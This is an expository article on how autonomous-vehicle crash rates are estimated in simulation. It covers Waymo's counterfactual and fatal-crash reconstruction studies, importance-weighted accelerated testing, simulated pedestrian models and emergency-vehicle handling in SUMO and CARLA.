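Benchmark scores help a developer choose between planners, but a company deciding whether to remove the safety driver from its cars needs to know how often the cars would crash. Most crashes involve another driver, so a simulated estimate depends on how quickly the simulated drivers react and how often they make mistakes. Waymo starts from real events and simulates what would have happened with a different driver in one of the cars. Researchers at the University of Michigan simulate traffic whose drivers make mistakes about as often as real ones do, then count the crashes.

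### When the safety driver takes over

When a safety driver brakes in time to prevent a crash, the record doesn't include that crash, so Waymo simulates what its software would have done if left in control. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, applied this method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with safety drivers around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019. The paper also covers 65,000 miles that the cars drove with nobody at the wheel up to September 2020.

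Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts with other road users, 18 real and 29 simulated. The cars actually touched something 20 times, but in two of those cases the simulation gave a worse result without the takeover, so they counted the simulated version. The list includes trivial events, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Eight contacts set off an airbag or would have done so, and five of those were simulated. They expected none of the 47 to cause severe injuries. The rate is about 2.9 per million miles for the 18 real contacts and about 7.6 for all 47, so more than half of the estimated rate comes from simulation.

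Each simulation starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration at the moment of the takeover. The program runs the software version the car was using at the time and calculates where the car would have gone. It then checks whether the simulated car would have overlapped with any other road user's recorded position.

An overlap does not always mean a crash, because this first check relies on log replay. In one example from Schwall and colleagues, a Waymo car slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the simulation, the Waymo car keeps slowing, and the car behind drives into it because it repeats its recorded movement, in which it never had to slow down.

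When there is an overlap, Waymo therefore replaces the other road user's recorded path with a model of how people avoid collisions. After a response time, the simulated person brakes or swerves within human limits. Waymo fitted these models to recorded crashes and near-crashes, with separate ones for heavy trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. The method replays the log up to the takeover and simulates reactive traffic for a few seconds afterwards, so errors have little time to build up. In more than 99.9% of takeovers, the simulation produced no contact.

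Waymo does not always assume that the other driver would react. In one event, a car drove towards the Waymo car on the wrong side of the road at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped in its lane and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver was too drunk or tired to respond. If that driver would have swerved, the list overcounts airbag crashes by one.

### How the reaction time changes the count

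Suppose the ego vehicle and the car behind it are both travelling at 15 m/s, 15 m apart, and the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops. It travels 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 m, so the car behind has 15 + 18.75 = 33.75 m in which to stop. If its driver brakes at 8.3 m/s² and takes about 0.3 s to reach that deceleration, the car needs 15.6 m to stop once braking begins, plus 15 m for every second the driver takes to react.

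A driver who reacts within 1.2 s stops in time, but one who takes 1.5 s to react hits the ego vehicle at a closing speed of about 8 m/s.

Suppose the fleet's records contain ten takeovers exactly like this one, and 30% of real drivers would take longer than 1.2 s to react. The expected number of crashes is three. A model in which everyone reacts after 1 s gives none, and one in which everyone reacts after 1.5 s gives ten.

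Schwall and colleagues used models with a single response to each situation because they are simpler and easier to explain. They acknowledge that some of the 29 simulated contacts might not have happened, and that a distracted driver might have crashed in a case where the simulation showed no contact. They suggest giving each event a probability of contact rather than a single outcome. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes Waymo's use of both kinds of model.

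Independent researchers have measured how much the choice of driver model matters. In 2017, Bärgman, Boda and Dozza took 34 real rear-end crashes from SHRP2, a large US study that recorded people's everyday driving, and simulated them with safety systems added to the car. The share of crashes prevented by a collision warning differed greatly between driver models built on different ideas of how drivers behave, but only slightly between similar models. The choice of model had little effect on the estimated benefit of automatic emergency braking, which does not rely on the driver to react.

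Regulators also rely on such models. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, describes two models of a "competent and careful" driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) applied them to 38 real near-crashes and found that they performed differently from the human drivers. It concludes that the models need substantial improvement before regulations rely on them. One weakness is that they do not adequately reflect how urgent a situation is, whereas people brake sooner and harder when a crash is closer.

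### Fatal crashes in Chandler

Schwall and colleagues' 6.1 million miles were too few to draw conclusions about fatal crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, therefore started from real ones. They identified all 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, a city in Waymo's Phoenix service area. An outside engineering firm, which did not know its client was Waymo, reconstructed the ones with enough evidence. The researchers excluded some crashes, such as those involving motorcycles or on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, which left 72. They then ran 91 simulations, each with the Waymo software in place of one human driver.

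The researchers first worked out where the two cars' paths would cross if neither driver responded to the other. They then chose the Waymo car's starting point so that, driving at its normal speed, it would reach the crossing point at the same moment as the other car. If they had started it where the human driver had been a few seconds before the crash, and that driver had been speeding, the Waymo car would have reached the junction later and missed the other car by luck. In the actual test, the Waymo software could detect the other car and respond to it.

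The simulated other driver never responded, even if the real one had braked. Scanlon and colleagues call this conservative, because drivers often try to avoid a crash. Waymo usually assumed that other drivers would respond after a takeover, so the two studies' collision counts are not comparable.

| Driver replaced by Waymo | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
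| The one who made the first unexpected move | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged crashes, another car hit the Waymo car from behind. In the four that became less severe, a driver turned left across its path. The largest improvement lowered the impact speed from 39 to 13 mph, which cut the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%.

The Waymo software avoided every crash in the first row, mostly by not running red lights, drifting out of its lane or turning across oncoming traffic as the original drivers had. The second row is therefore a better test of skill. The software prevented 20 of those 32 crashes without hard braking or sharp steering, often by slowing early.

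Every case in the set is one in which human drivers failed, so the design can find crashes that the Waymo software would prevent, but not crashes that it would add in situations a human would have handled. Scanlon and colleagues similarly note that an automated system may fail in ways that people do not, and that people may misread what it is about to do.

Other details could change individual results. The reconstructions mostly leave out uninvolved traffic, so no queue of cars hides a driver about to turn. Each crash also has only one reconstructed version, except where the timing of a traffic light was unknown. Scanlon and colleagues ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result, but the runs barely differed because they all started from the same speeds and positions. They acknowledge that some of the junction crashes were avoided only narrowly. A turning car that arrived slightly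 earlier could have changed the outcome.

### An attentive driver for comparison

Many of the drivers in the Chandler crashes were drunk, and others may have been tired or distracted, so doing better than them is a low standard. Waymo therefore built NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger.

A fixed reaction time would not work well for such a model, because real conflicts rarely have a clear starting moment. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes an alternative that treats reacting as a gradual change of belief. Suppose a driver expects an oncoming car to wait before turning left. Timing starts when the oncoming car first does something unexpected, such as creeping forward, and the driver acts once enough surprising evidence has built up. The evidence builds faster if the car swings across suddenly than if it creeps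 out, so the driver responds sooner.

Waymo's analysts mark when the surprising evidence starts and ends in recorded conflicts, and fit a statistical model that predicts response time from the interval between the two. After the predicted response time, the simulated driver brakes at up to 8.3 m/s² and may also swerve.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) applied the model to the 16 Chandler cases in which the Waymo car had to brake hard or swerve. The Waymo software avoided 12 of the 16 collisions and the attentive driver avoided 10. The Waymo software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the attentive driver.

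A lead of two collisions is small, and it depends on the simulated driver's response times. In three of its six collisions, the simulated driver had not begun to brake or swerve before impact. A slightly faster driver might have avoided one or two of these and eliminated the difference. The Waymo software had a lower injury risk than the simulated driver in all six, which is better evidence that it reacts sooner than an attentive person.

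The comparison covers only the last moments before a crash, because until then the simulated driver travels exactly as the Waymo car did, including any early slowing. This isolates the emergency response, but the model cannot show how an attentive human would have approached the junction. In one case the model did worse than the real driver, who had been travelling slightly below the speed limit. The simulated driver was travelling at the limit, as the Waymo car was, and did not slow down in time.

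Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), developed with researchers at TU Delft in the Netherlands. ReD keeps updating its estimate of what other road users intend to do and picks a response that allows for the uncertainty. Unlike NIEON, it can slow down before a conflict develops. It also doesn't need people to mark the start and end of each conflict, so Waymo could use it on thousands of scenarios. The announcement includes no new count of crashes avoided by the Waymo software and by ReD. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) uses the same method, and its simulation data are public, so outside researchers can check how the simulated drivers behave.

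Waymo regularly runs comparisons of this kind on a much larger set of situations. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the company cannot repeat a large number of test-track runs for every software release, so it simulates many of them, including some that are entirely invented. These tests measure how well the car responds once a dangerous situation has begun, so estimating a crash rate also requires knowing how often such situations arise.

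### Traffic that makes mistakes

The Michigan researchers try to include that frequency in the simulation itself, which they call a naturalistic driving environment. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes how to build a simple one from two large sets of driving recordings made by the University of Michigan. The developers use the recordings to calculate how often drivers accelerate, brake or cut in at each combination of speed and gap. Each simulated driver then picks an action at random at every step according to those frequencies, so a few will brake late or cut in too close.

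Ordinary rule-based traffic contains no such mistakes. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) tested the same simple rule-based planner in a naturalistic environment and in SUMO's rule-based traffic, with five million 400 m drives (about 1.2 million miles) in each. There were 276 crashes in the naturalistic environment and none in SUMO. SUMO's designers made its drivers avoid crashes, so the absence of crashes there is not evidence of how safe the planner is.

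The 276 crashes may not be realistic either. They work out to about one every 4,500 miles, whereas Scanlon and colleagues cite an estimate of one police-reported crash per half-million miles for human drivers in the United States. People do not report many minor crashes, but that is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference. Either the planner drove very badly or the simulated drivers made too many mistakes, and the crash count alone cannot show which.

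TeraSim, a newer Michigan simulator, deals with this by adjusting the mistakes until the crash rate is right. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a version for Mcity, the university's test track for self-driving cars. Its background cars follow IDM, with settings fitted to recordings of real drivers, and a standard lane-changing rule. These rules do not produce realistic crashes, so the developers add human errors, each with its own probability. They chose the probabilities so that the rate, types and locations of simulated crashes matched five years of Michigan crash records.

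*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) uses studies of crash causes to estimate how much each kind of error contributes to each kind of crash. It then assumes that the number of crashes caused by an error rises in proportion to how often drivers make it. For example, if simulated drivers ran red lights on 1 in 10,000 approaches and this caused two crashes per million miles, but crash records showed three, the method would raise the error rate to 1.5 in 10,000.

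This works well when one mistake is enough to cause a crash, but many crashes need two. If a crash happens only when one driver runs a red light and another fails to look, its rate depends on the product of the two error rates. Raising each error rate by half would multiply the crash rate by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, giving 4.5 crashes per million miles instead of three. The developers call the assumption simplifying but necessary.

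The match with the Michigan records is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the developers tuned the simulator to those records. Predicting crashes in a different city or year would be a better test. The records cover 2016 to 2021, including the first year of the pandemic. Schwall and colleagues excluded their safety-driver miles from 2020 because traffic that year was unusual.

### Making rare mistakes common

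Even if simulated drivers made realistic mistakes, a simulator would spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving. The direct method of estimating a crash rate, set out in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), is to run n tests and divide the number of crashes by n. If one encounter in a million ended in a crash, ten million tests would produce only about ten crashes.

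Accelerated testing makes dangerous acts more common than they really are and then corrects for it. Each crash counts in proportion to how rare the act that led to it is:

crash rate = (1/n) × Σ (crash × p/q)

Here "crash" is 1 if the test ended in a crash and 0 otherwise, p is the real probability of what the other drivers did in that test, and q is the probability the tester assigned to that behaviour.

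Suppose that in 1 of 100,000 encounters, another driver cuts in very close, and that the ego vehicle crashes in 1 of 10 such cases. The tester makes the cut-in happen in 1 of 10 tests. A thousand tests then contain about 100 cut-ins and 10 crashes. Each crash has a weight of

(1/100,000) / (1/10) = 0.0001

The ten weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 tests gives 0.000001, or one crash per million encounters. The direct method would need about ten million tests to produce ten crashes, so the accelerated test is 10,000 times faster in this example.

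Real tests involve many decisions, and a test's weight is the product of the weights of all of them. The tests in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* last up to 20 s, with a decision every tenth of a second. If the tester makes ordinary driving 5% less likely at each of 200 steps, a test in which nobody does anything unusual has a weight of (1/0.95)^200, or about 28,500. One crash in such a test would outweigh all the others. If the tester makes this change at only one critical moment, the weight is about 1.05.

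*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* uses dense reinforcement learning, which trains the hostile traffic only on moments that could lead to a crash. The traffic therefore drives normally most of the time and misbehaves when a crash is possible.

Crashes are more common in some locations than others. In the Mcity test, increasing dangerous acts by the same amount at every location made the crash estimate slower to settle, so the test varied the increase by location.

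*TeraSim* (2025) reports that such traffic can also expose failures that nobody had thought to test. Because the other cars respond to the ego vehicle throughout a drive, several unlikely events can follow one another, and different driving systems run into different kinds of trouble. SafeBench also searches for crashes, in CARLA, but it does not track how rare each event is, which this method also requires.

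### Errors that more tests do not fix

The weights are only as accurate as the assumed real frequencies. If the close cut-in happens in 1 of 300,000 encounters, not the assumed 1 of 100,000, the true crash rate is one per three million encounters and the estimate is three times too high. Running a million tests instead of a thousand would shrink the random error from about 32% to 1%, but it would not correct this overestimate.

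Estimating the frequency of such a rare act takes a lot of recorded driving. In a million recorded encounters, a tester would expect to find about ten of these cut-ins. With ten sightings, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly double the estimate. Getting within 20% would take almost ten million encounters. Accelerated testing therefore still needs the huge amounts of driving data that Kalra and Paddock described, but the data must come from the human drivers around the car under test instead of the car itself. This still greatly reduces the driving needed, because a developer can use the same recordings to test every new version of the software.

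Simulated maneuvers also have to resemble real ones. In the 2022 naturalistic environment, a car changes lane in a single step of a tenth of a second, instead of the several seconds a real lane change takes, so the car behind gets no warning. Some of the starting distances and speeds also come from arbitrary ranges instead of from the recordings. These choices are reasonable for comparing estimation methods, but the resulting crash rate does not apply to any real road.

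Dangers the tester did not think to boost are a more serious problem. Suppose another act happens once in 500,000 encounters and always causes a crash. The true rate is then three crashes per million encounters, one from the cut-in and two from the other act. In a thousand tests, the other act has a 0.2% chance of appearing, so the estimate will almost always be one per million. If it does appear, that crash has a weight of about 1.1, and the estimate jumps to more than one crash per thousand encounters.

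The method is correct on average, but nearly every individual run reports a rate that is too low. Xu and colleagues cite studies that found older weighting methods of this kind may consistently underestimate the risk from complex systems. A machine-learning planner may have weaknesses that its developers cannot guess, so it is hard to know which acts to boost. Using several independent ways of choosing these acts would help, since one may reveal a danger that another misses.

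Real drivers may also make different mistakes around a self-driving car than around each other. TeraSim's error rates come from crashes that were overwhelmingly between human drivers. In Schwall and colleagues' data, 14 of the 18 real contacts were another vehicle hitting the Waymo car from behind, whereas rear-end collisions are about a third of police-reported crashes on similar US roads. The comparison is rough, because Waymo counted very light bumps that nobody would report to the police. But Schwall and colleagues also describe pedestrians and cyclists who touched a Waymo car just after it had stopped, perhaps because they did not expect it to stop. A simulator tuned only to crashes between human drivers would reproduce such mistakes at the wrong rate.

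## Simulated pedestrians

Simulated cars follow lanes and usually respond to a car ahead, while a person crossing on foot can wait, set off, hesitate halfway and step back. Most simulators leave out nearly all of this pedestrian behaviour, so a planner can pass its tests among pedestrians who behave quite unlike real ones.

### How simulators move people on foot

In CARLA's scripted events, a pedestrian steps out when the ego vehicle reaches a trigger point. The AI walker controller moves the ordinary pedestrians. Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* that a tester gives the controller a destination and a top speed. The controller moves the pedestrian along a map of walkable ground, with simple avoidance of anything nearby, but it does not predict where a car is going or decide whether to cross.

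nuPlan replays pedestrians even in its reactive test, as Motional's *International Teams Advance AV Research in 2023 nuPlan Challenge* (2023) confirms. A pedestrian who let a car pass before crossing will set off at the same moment in every test, whether or not the ego vehicle has passed.

Learned traffic models such as SMART simulate pedestrians and cyclists jointly with cars, so a simulated person can respond to traffic. It is hard to tell how well the models do this, because Waymo's realism score averages over all kinds of road user, and a model that moves cars well and people badly can still score highly. ReactSim-Bench's main collision figures cover only vehicles.

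### The social force model

Many simulated pedestrians descend from the social force model, which Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, introduced in 1995. It treats a person's wishes as if they were physical pushes and pulls:

acceleration = (v₀e − v)/τ + push from other people + push from walls and other borders + pull of attractions + random variation

Here v is the person's current velocity, v₀ is their desired speed, which averages 1.34 m/s, and e is the direction of their destination. The time τ, set at 0.5 s, controls how quickly they return to the desired speed. Other people exert a repulsive force that is stronger at close range and extends further in the direction they are walking, because they need room for their next step. Shop windows or friends can exert an attractive force. Anything outside a 200° field of view has half the effect.

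A wall at distance d metres pushes a pedestrian away with an acceleration of (10/0.2) × exp(−d/0.2) m/s². At 1 m this is 0.34 m/s², weaker than the 1.34/0.5 = 2.7 m/s² that drives a stationary person forward. The two balance about 0.6 m from the wall, where someone walking straight at it would come to rest.

With these few terms, simulated crowds form lanes of people walking the same way, and two groups meeting at a narrow door take turns to pass through, as real crowds do. But the original model has no term for cars. If a simulator treated a car as a moving wall with the same settings, a pedestrian would barely respond until the car was a metre away, a tenth of a second before contact at 10 m/s. A longer-range push would make people keep their distance from parked cars too, because the wall term depends on distance, not arrival time. The model also has no step in which a person watches a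 car, waits for a gap or decides to cross. Helbing and Molnár intended it for routine, almost automatic walking and left choices that need deliberation to decision models.

### One crossing with three pedestrians

Suppose the ego vehicle is 40 m from a crossing and travelling at 10 m/s, so it is 4 s away. A pedestrian stands at the kerb and needs 3 s to cross the 3.6 m lane at 1.2 m/s. If the planner brakes gently, at 1 m/s² for 2 s, and then holds 8 m/s, the vehicle reaches the crossing after 4.75 s.

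| Pedestrian | Steps out | If the car holds 8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed | After 4.5 s | Walks into the side of the car |
| Scripted, triggered at 15 m | After 2.9 s | The car hits them |
| Responsive | After 1.5 s, or waits | Clears the lane 0.25 s before the car, or stays at the kerb |

In the recording, the pedestrian stepped off the kerb just after a car, still travelling at 10 m/s, had cleared the crossing. In the test, the ego vehicle slows down and reaches the crossing late, so the replayed pedestrian walks into it. If the planner had held 10 m/s, there would have been no collision. Training on such scenes rewards a planner for driving past people at the kerb as if they will always keep out of its way.

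The scripted pedestrian walks out without looking. The planner can still stop within the remaining 15 m by braking at 2.1 m/s². But if every pedestrian who appears at a kerb does the same, the safest policy is to stop for everyone at a kerb, including people waiting for a bus.

The responsive pedestrian watches the car slow down. After 1.5 s the car is 26 m away and moving at 8.5 m/s, which leaves her about 3.1 s, just enough to cross. Some people would cross and others would wait. If she crosses and the planner keeps braking at 1 m/s², the car arrives a second after she has left the lane. If the planner speeds up again, she may have to run or step back. Only the responsive pedestrian tests whether the planner's slight slowing signals anything to a pedestrian and whether the planner can handle the response.

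People misread slowing cars. In *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, 29 people made crossing decisions in front of a simulated automated car. When the car was slowing for traffic lights rather than for them, they crossed in 57% of trials. Two kinds of external signal on the car hardly changed this rate (54% and 57%). The researchers excluded a thirtieth participant, whom the car hit in 17 of 18 such trials.

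### What people do at the kerb

Whether people cross depends strongly on how long the car will take to arrive, but they don't judge this time perfectly. Given the same arrival time, they tend to cross more readily in front of a faster car, perhaps because it is farther away. At 4 s, a car doing 35 mph is 63 m away and one doing 25 mph is 45 m away. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) notes that the effect of speed tends to reverse when the car is giving way, and that stopping well short of the crossing encourages people to go.

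In *Explaining human interactions on the road*, Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce five such behaviours in one model. Drivers speed up when they do not intend to give way, and brake more than they need to when they do. Pedestrians hesitate before crossing in front of a car that is giving way, hesitate in front of one that is not, and often set off before a yielding car has stopped.

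A model that considered only the next half-second reproduced two of the five behaviours. When the model also estimated the other person's intentions, simulated pedestrians hesitated in front of a car that was not yielding, but simulated drivers still did not signal with their speed. They did so only when they looked further ahead and considered how their own braking would change what the pedestrian did. The full model also includes errors in perception. Overestimating a car's distance is much more dangerous for a pedestrian than underestimating it, so simulated pedestrians are more cautious when they are uncertain.

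Markkula and colleagues then compared the model with people in two experiments at the University of Leeds:

- Sixty people stood in a virtual-reality room and decided whether to cross between two cars, with gaps of 2 to 5 s. In 2,880 of the 7,200 trials the second car gave way. In those trials, crossings came in two clusters, one early and one as the car was nearly stationary. Only versions of the model that filtered noisy observations and built up evidence before acting reproduced this.
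- Thirty-two pairs, one person in a driving simulator and the other on foot, met 1,280 times in a shared virtual street. The car was 3 to 7 s away when the pedestrian received the cue to step up to the kerb, and half of the encounters had a zebra crossing. Who went first depended on both the time gap and the crossing, and the model predicted both effects well.

The second experiment is the stronger test, because Markkula and colleagues used the first to choose among versions of the model. They did not fit the model to either data set, but they discarded settings that left the simulated people stuck. The pedestrians in both experiments were at most 36 years old and were in no danger from real cars, so the results may not carry over to older or more cautious people.

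### Does a learned model interact, or only predict?

In *Beyond RMSE*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested whether machine-learned models reproduce known patterns of human interaction. They studied cars on two US motorways, but the method also applies to pedestrians. RMSE, or root mean square error, is a distance measure similar to ADE that penalises large misses more.

The three models had errors of 4.5, 5.6 and 6.2 m five seconds ahead. Yet all three matched the recordings almost exactly on which car passed the merging point first, even though one of them predicted each car without any information about the others. The car already ahead usually goes first, so a model can get this right without any interaction.

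The models did worse on courtesy. On one motorway, drivers changed lane more often when a merging car was due to arrive within a second of them, and none of the models reproduced this. But the human pattern could easily be due to chance, since it reached statistical significance in only one of ten comparisons, with a p-value of 0.037.

Correctly predicting who crosses first is therefore weak evidence that a simulated pedestrian is responding to the car. Markkula and colleagues' second experiment partly avoids this problem, because a zebra crossing changes who has priority without changing anyone's speed or distance.

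### Changing the pedestrian in a planner test

Wang, Dogar and colleagues put the Leeds model, COMMOTIONS, into CARLA and compared it with the simulator's own walker. A car approached a zebra crossing at 30 km/h, and the pedestrian appeared 2 m from the kerb when the car was 6, 10, 14 or 18 s away. The car used either CARLA's simple rule-based controller or Autoware, a complete open-source driving system. The team ran every combination 20 times.

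The COMMOTIONS pedestrian had no collisions with either driving system, while CARLA's walker had several, mostly when the car started 10 to 14 s away. The share of COMMOTIONS pedestrians who crossed before the car rose from about 10% when it started 6 s away to nearly 100% at 18 s, as it does with people. CARLA's walker showed no clear trend. At 6 s, CARLA's controller braked hard in more than 80% of runs with CARLA's walker and in under 20% with the COMMOTIONS pedestrian.

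The same driving software therefore looked much less safe with the less realistic pedestrian. The comparison is imperfect because CARLA can place its walkers only at certain points, so the two pedestrians did not start from exactly the same place. The absence of collisions also does not prove that the new pedestrian is realistic, since a very careful one would also avoid collisions. However, eight of the 100 simulated COMMOTIONS pedestrians had a close encounter, in which less than 1.5 s passed between one road user leaving the crossing point and the other reaching it.

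Wang, Dogar and colleagues then tuned the distance at which CARLA's controller starts to brake, separately for the risky COMMOTIONS encounters, for random ones, and for a rule-based jaywalker that may dash out, freeze mid-road or retreat. They tested every version on the same 100 COMMOTIONS pedestrians.

| Controller tuned on | Smallest time margin | Runs with hard braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
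| Nothing (default) | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Risky COMMOTIONS encounters | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random COMMOTIONS encounters | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Jaywalker | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning on the jaywalker made the car brake too early, as tuning on the scripted pedestrian in the worked example would. The quarter-second delay is trivial, so the hard braking in 38% of runs is better evidence of the harm. The test favours the controllers tuned on COMMOTIONS because it uses the same pedestrian model. The jaywalker-tuned car might do better if real people were less predictable than the COMMOTIONS pedestrians.

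### Pedestrians trained by trial and error

*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) describes a pedestrian trained in CARLA by reinforcement learning. Every 0.3 s, the pedestrian chooses to stop, walk, run or step back, and a change of movement takes effect about 0.35 s later. It receives noisy distances to the two nearest approaching cars in each lane, up to 70 m away.

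The simulated pedestrian hesitated more in dense traffic, although nobody had programmed it to hesitate. It also accepted smaller gaps after a long wait, turned back from risky crossings and crossed busy roads lane by lane. These effects go in the same direction as published findings on human pedestrians, but their sizes mostly don't match exactly.

Over 10,000 attempted crossings, it reached the other side in 82.3%, did not cross in 10.2% and collided with a car in 7.5%. CARLA's walker collided in 23.3% of 2,000 runs. The new pedestrian is a clear improvement, but no real person collides with a car on one crossing in 13. Part of the reason is the traffic, because the developers switched off yielding to pedestrians during training. The reward may be another part. A successful crossing earns 45 points in total, a collision costs 120, and waiting out the full minute costs 12. If p is the chance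 of a collision, crossing is worth more than never crossing as long as

45 × (1 − p) − 120 × p > −12

which holds for any p below about 0.35. On those numbers alone, the pedestrian prefers a one-in-three risk of a collision to staying on the kerb, although waiting for a better gap is usually better still. A planner tested against it would meet far too many reckless people. This makes it useful for finding failures but not for estimating how often they would happen.

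The training also leaves out traffic signals, jaywalking and groups of pedestrians. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) instead generates near-collisions in which pedestrians become more likely to yield when a nearby car accelerates.

### Crossing in front of driverless cars

Nearly all of this evidence concerns cars with human drivers, or cars that participants believed had them. If people behave differently around driverless cars, pedestrian models fitted to this evidence will be wrong in the situation developers want to test.

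The evidence so far is mixed. In *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions*, Jayaraman, Tilbury and colleagues (2020) found that people crossing in front of automated cars in virtual reality behaved much like pedestrians in published studies of ordinary traffic. *eHMI*, a 2021 review, describes a street test of a car fitted with a fake lidar to make it look self-driving. Every pedestrian crossed without hesitation, but the result comes from video of a single kind of site, just after a roundabout.

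In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used near-collisions recorded in six US cities to train two pedestrian models, one on encounters with the recording car, which carries conspicuous sensors, and the other on encounters with ordinary cars. Pedestrians reacted sooner, walked more slowly and yielded more often near the sensor car, but the yielding rates come from data the models generated. The recording car may also have driven differently from the others, so its appearance may not explain the difference in pedestrians' behaviour.

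Familiarity may also change how people respond. In *Pedestrians perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours*, Hulse analysed 330 real encounters with driverless shuttle pods in a shared space. People were bolder in the early crossings than in later ones, and they mostly gave way when passing a pod. By contrast, in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (Chang, Yi and colleagues, 2025), 33 people trusted robotaxis more after spending 20 minutes repeatedly crossing a road the cars used in China. The cars always responded safely, and the study reports questionnaire answers, not the gaps people accepted. If greater trust leads people to step out sooner, a pedestrian model fitted to first encounters will be too cautious for a city where robotaxis are common.

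## Simulated emergency vehicles

Most simulated road users follow the same traffic rules as the ego vehicle, but an ambulance on a call may run a red light or drive on the wrong side of the road, and everyone near it has to react. Under the Government of Quebec's *Traffic rules for emergency vehicles*, emergency drivers who have switched on their lights or siren may override some rules if it is safe to do so, and other road users must give way. When an emergency vehicle uses a siren and at least one visible red light, California law requires drivers to pull over to the right-hand edge of the road and stay stopped until it has passed, according to the law firm Shouse Law.

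Ordinary traffic models handle emergency vehicles badly. A car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets its speed by the vehicle ahead, so it doesn't react to a fire engine behind it. Cars replayed from recorded traffic pull over only if a fire engine came past during the recording. When cars do pull over, a planner that expects them to keep to their lanes will be wrong about all of them at once, and it may have to break a traffic rule itself to get out of the way. *Analysis of the traffic behavior of emergency vehicles* (Bieker-Walz, Behrisch and Junghans, 2018) cites research in which vehicles using lights and siren were four times as likely as ordinary ones to be in a fatal crash.

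### SUMO's blue-light rules

Bieker-Walz and colleagues added emergency vehicles to SUMO, the rule-based traffic simulator from the German Aerospace Center. A tester gives a vehicle a "blue light device", which switches its special rights on and off. According to SUMO's *Emergency Vehicle Simulation*, a vehicle with the device on ignores red lights. If it is stuck for more than a second, it takes any lane that lets it move forward. If it reaches a junction in the wrong turning lane, the program moves it to one from which it can turn. Testers can also let it exceed the speed limit, for example by half.

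Simulated cars up to 25 m ahead of an emergency vehicle form a corridor. Cars in the leftmost lane move to its left edge, cars in all other lanes move right, and none change lanes until the emergency vehicle has passed. The 25 m comes from a study of how far away drivers can hear a siren. To be heard, the siren must be louder than about 100 dB outside the car, because the bodywork absorbs about 30 dB and the remaining sound must exceed the 70 dB of conversation or radio inside. Drivers who check their mirrors could see the flashing lights from farther away, but the rule does not account for this.

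In SUMO, a driver near an emergency vehicle has a 57.7% chance each second of starting to move aside, and one farther off has an 18.9% chance. An ambulance driving at 12.5 m/s towards a stationary queue covers 25 m in 2 s. If the higher rate applies throughout, 18% of the drivers (0.423²) have not begun to move when it reaches them, compared with 66% (0.811²) at the lower rate. The tester sets the distance at which "near" begins, and that setting largely determines whether the ambulance gets through.

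Bieker-Walz and colleagues mention news reports of drivers who failed to form a corridor or drove down it to get ahead, but their model leaves this out. The corridor rule also reflects German practice. In San Francisco, a driver in the left lane should move right, so a developer testing a car for that city would have to change the rule first.

Bieker-Walz and colleagues compared SUMO with real traffic at a busy junction in Brunswick, using more than 7,000 trips by 24 emergency vehicles and an hour of camera data on other traffic. Simulated vehicles crossed faster than real ones, partly because SUMO's cars do not slow down for bends. Real emergency vehicles turned right about 7 km/h faster than private cars, which saved them about a second. Some that went straight on took over 60 s, whereas ordinary cars usually needed less than 10 s. Other road users may have been blocking these emergency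 vehicles, or the junction may have been their destination. The comparison covers only crossing speeds, so it does not show whether real drivers move aside at 25 m or in the way the rule assumes.

### One scripted ambulance in CARLA

In scenario 11 of CARLA's *Traffic Scenarios*, an emergency vehicle comes up behind the ego vehicle on a motorway, and the ego vehicle is expected to change lanes to let it pass. ScenarioRunner calls this event YieldToEmergencyVehicle. CARLA's ordinary background cars have no rule for making way, so only the ego vehicle has to yield.

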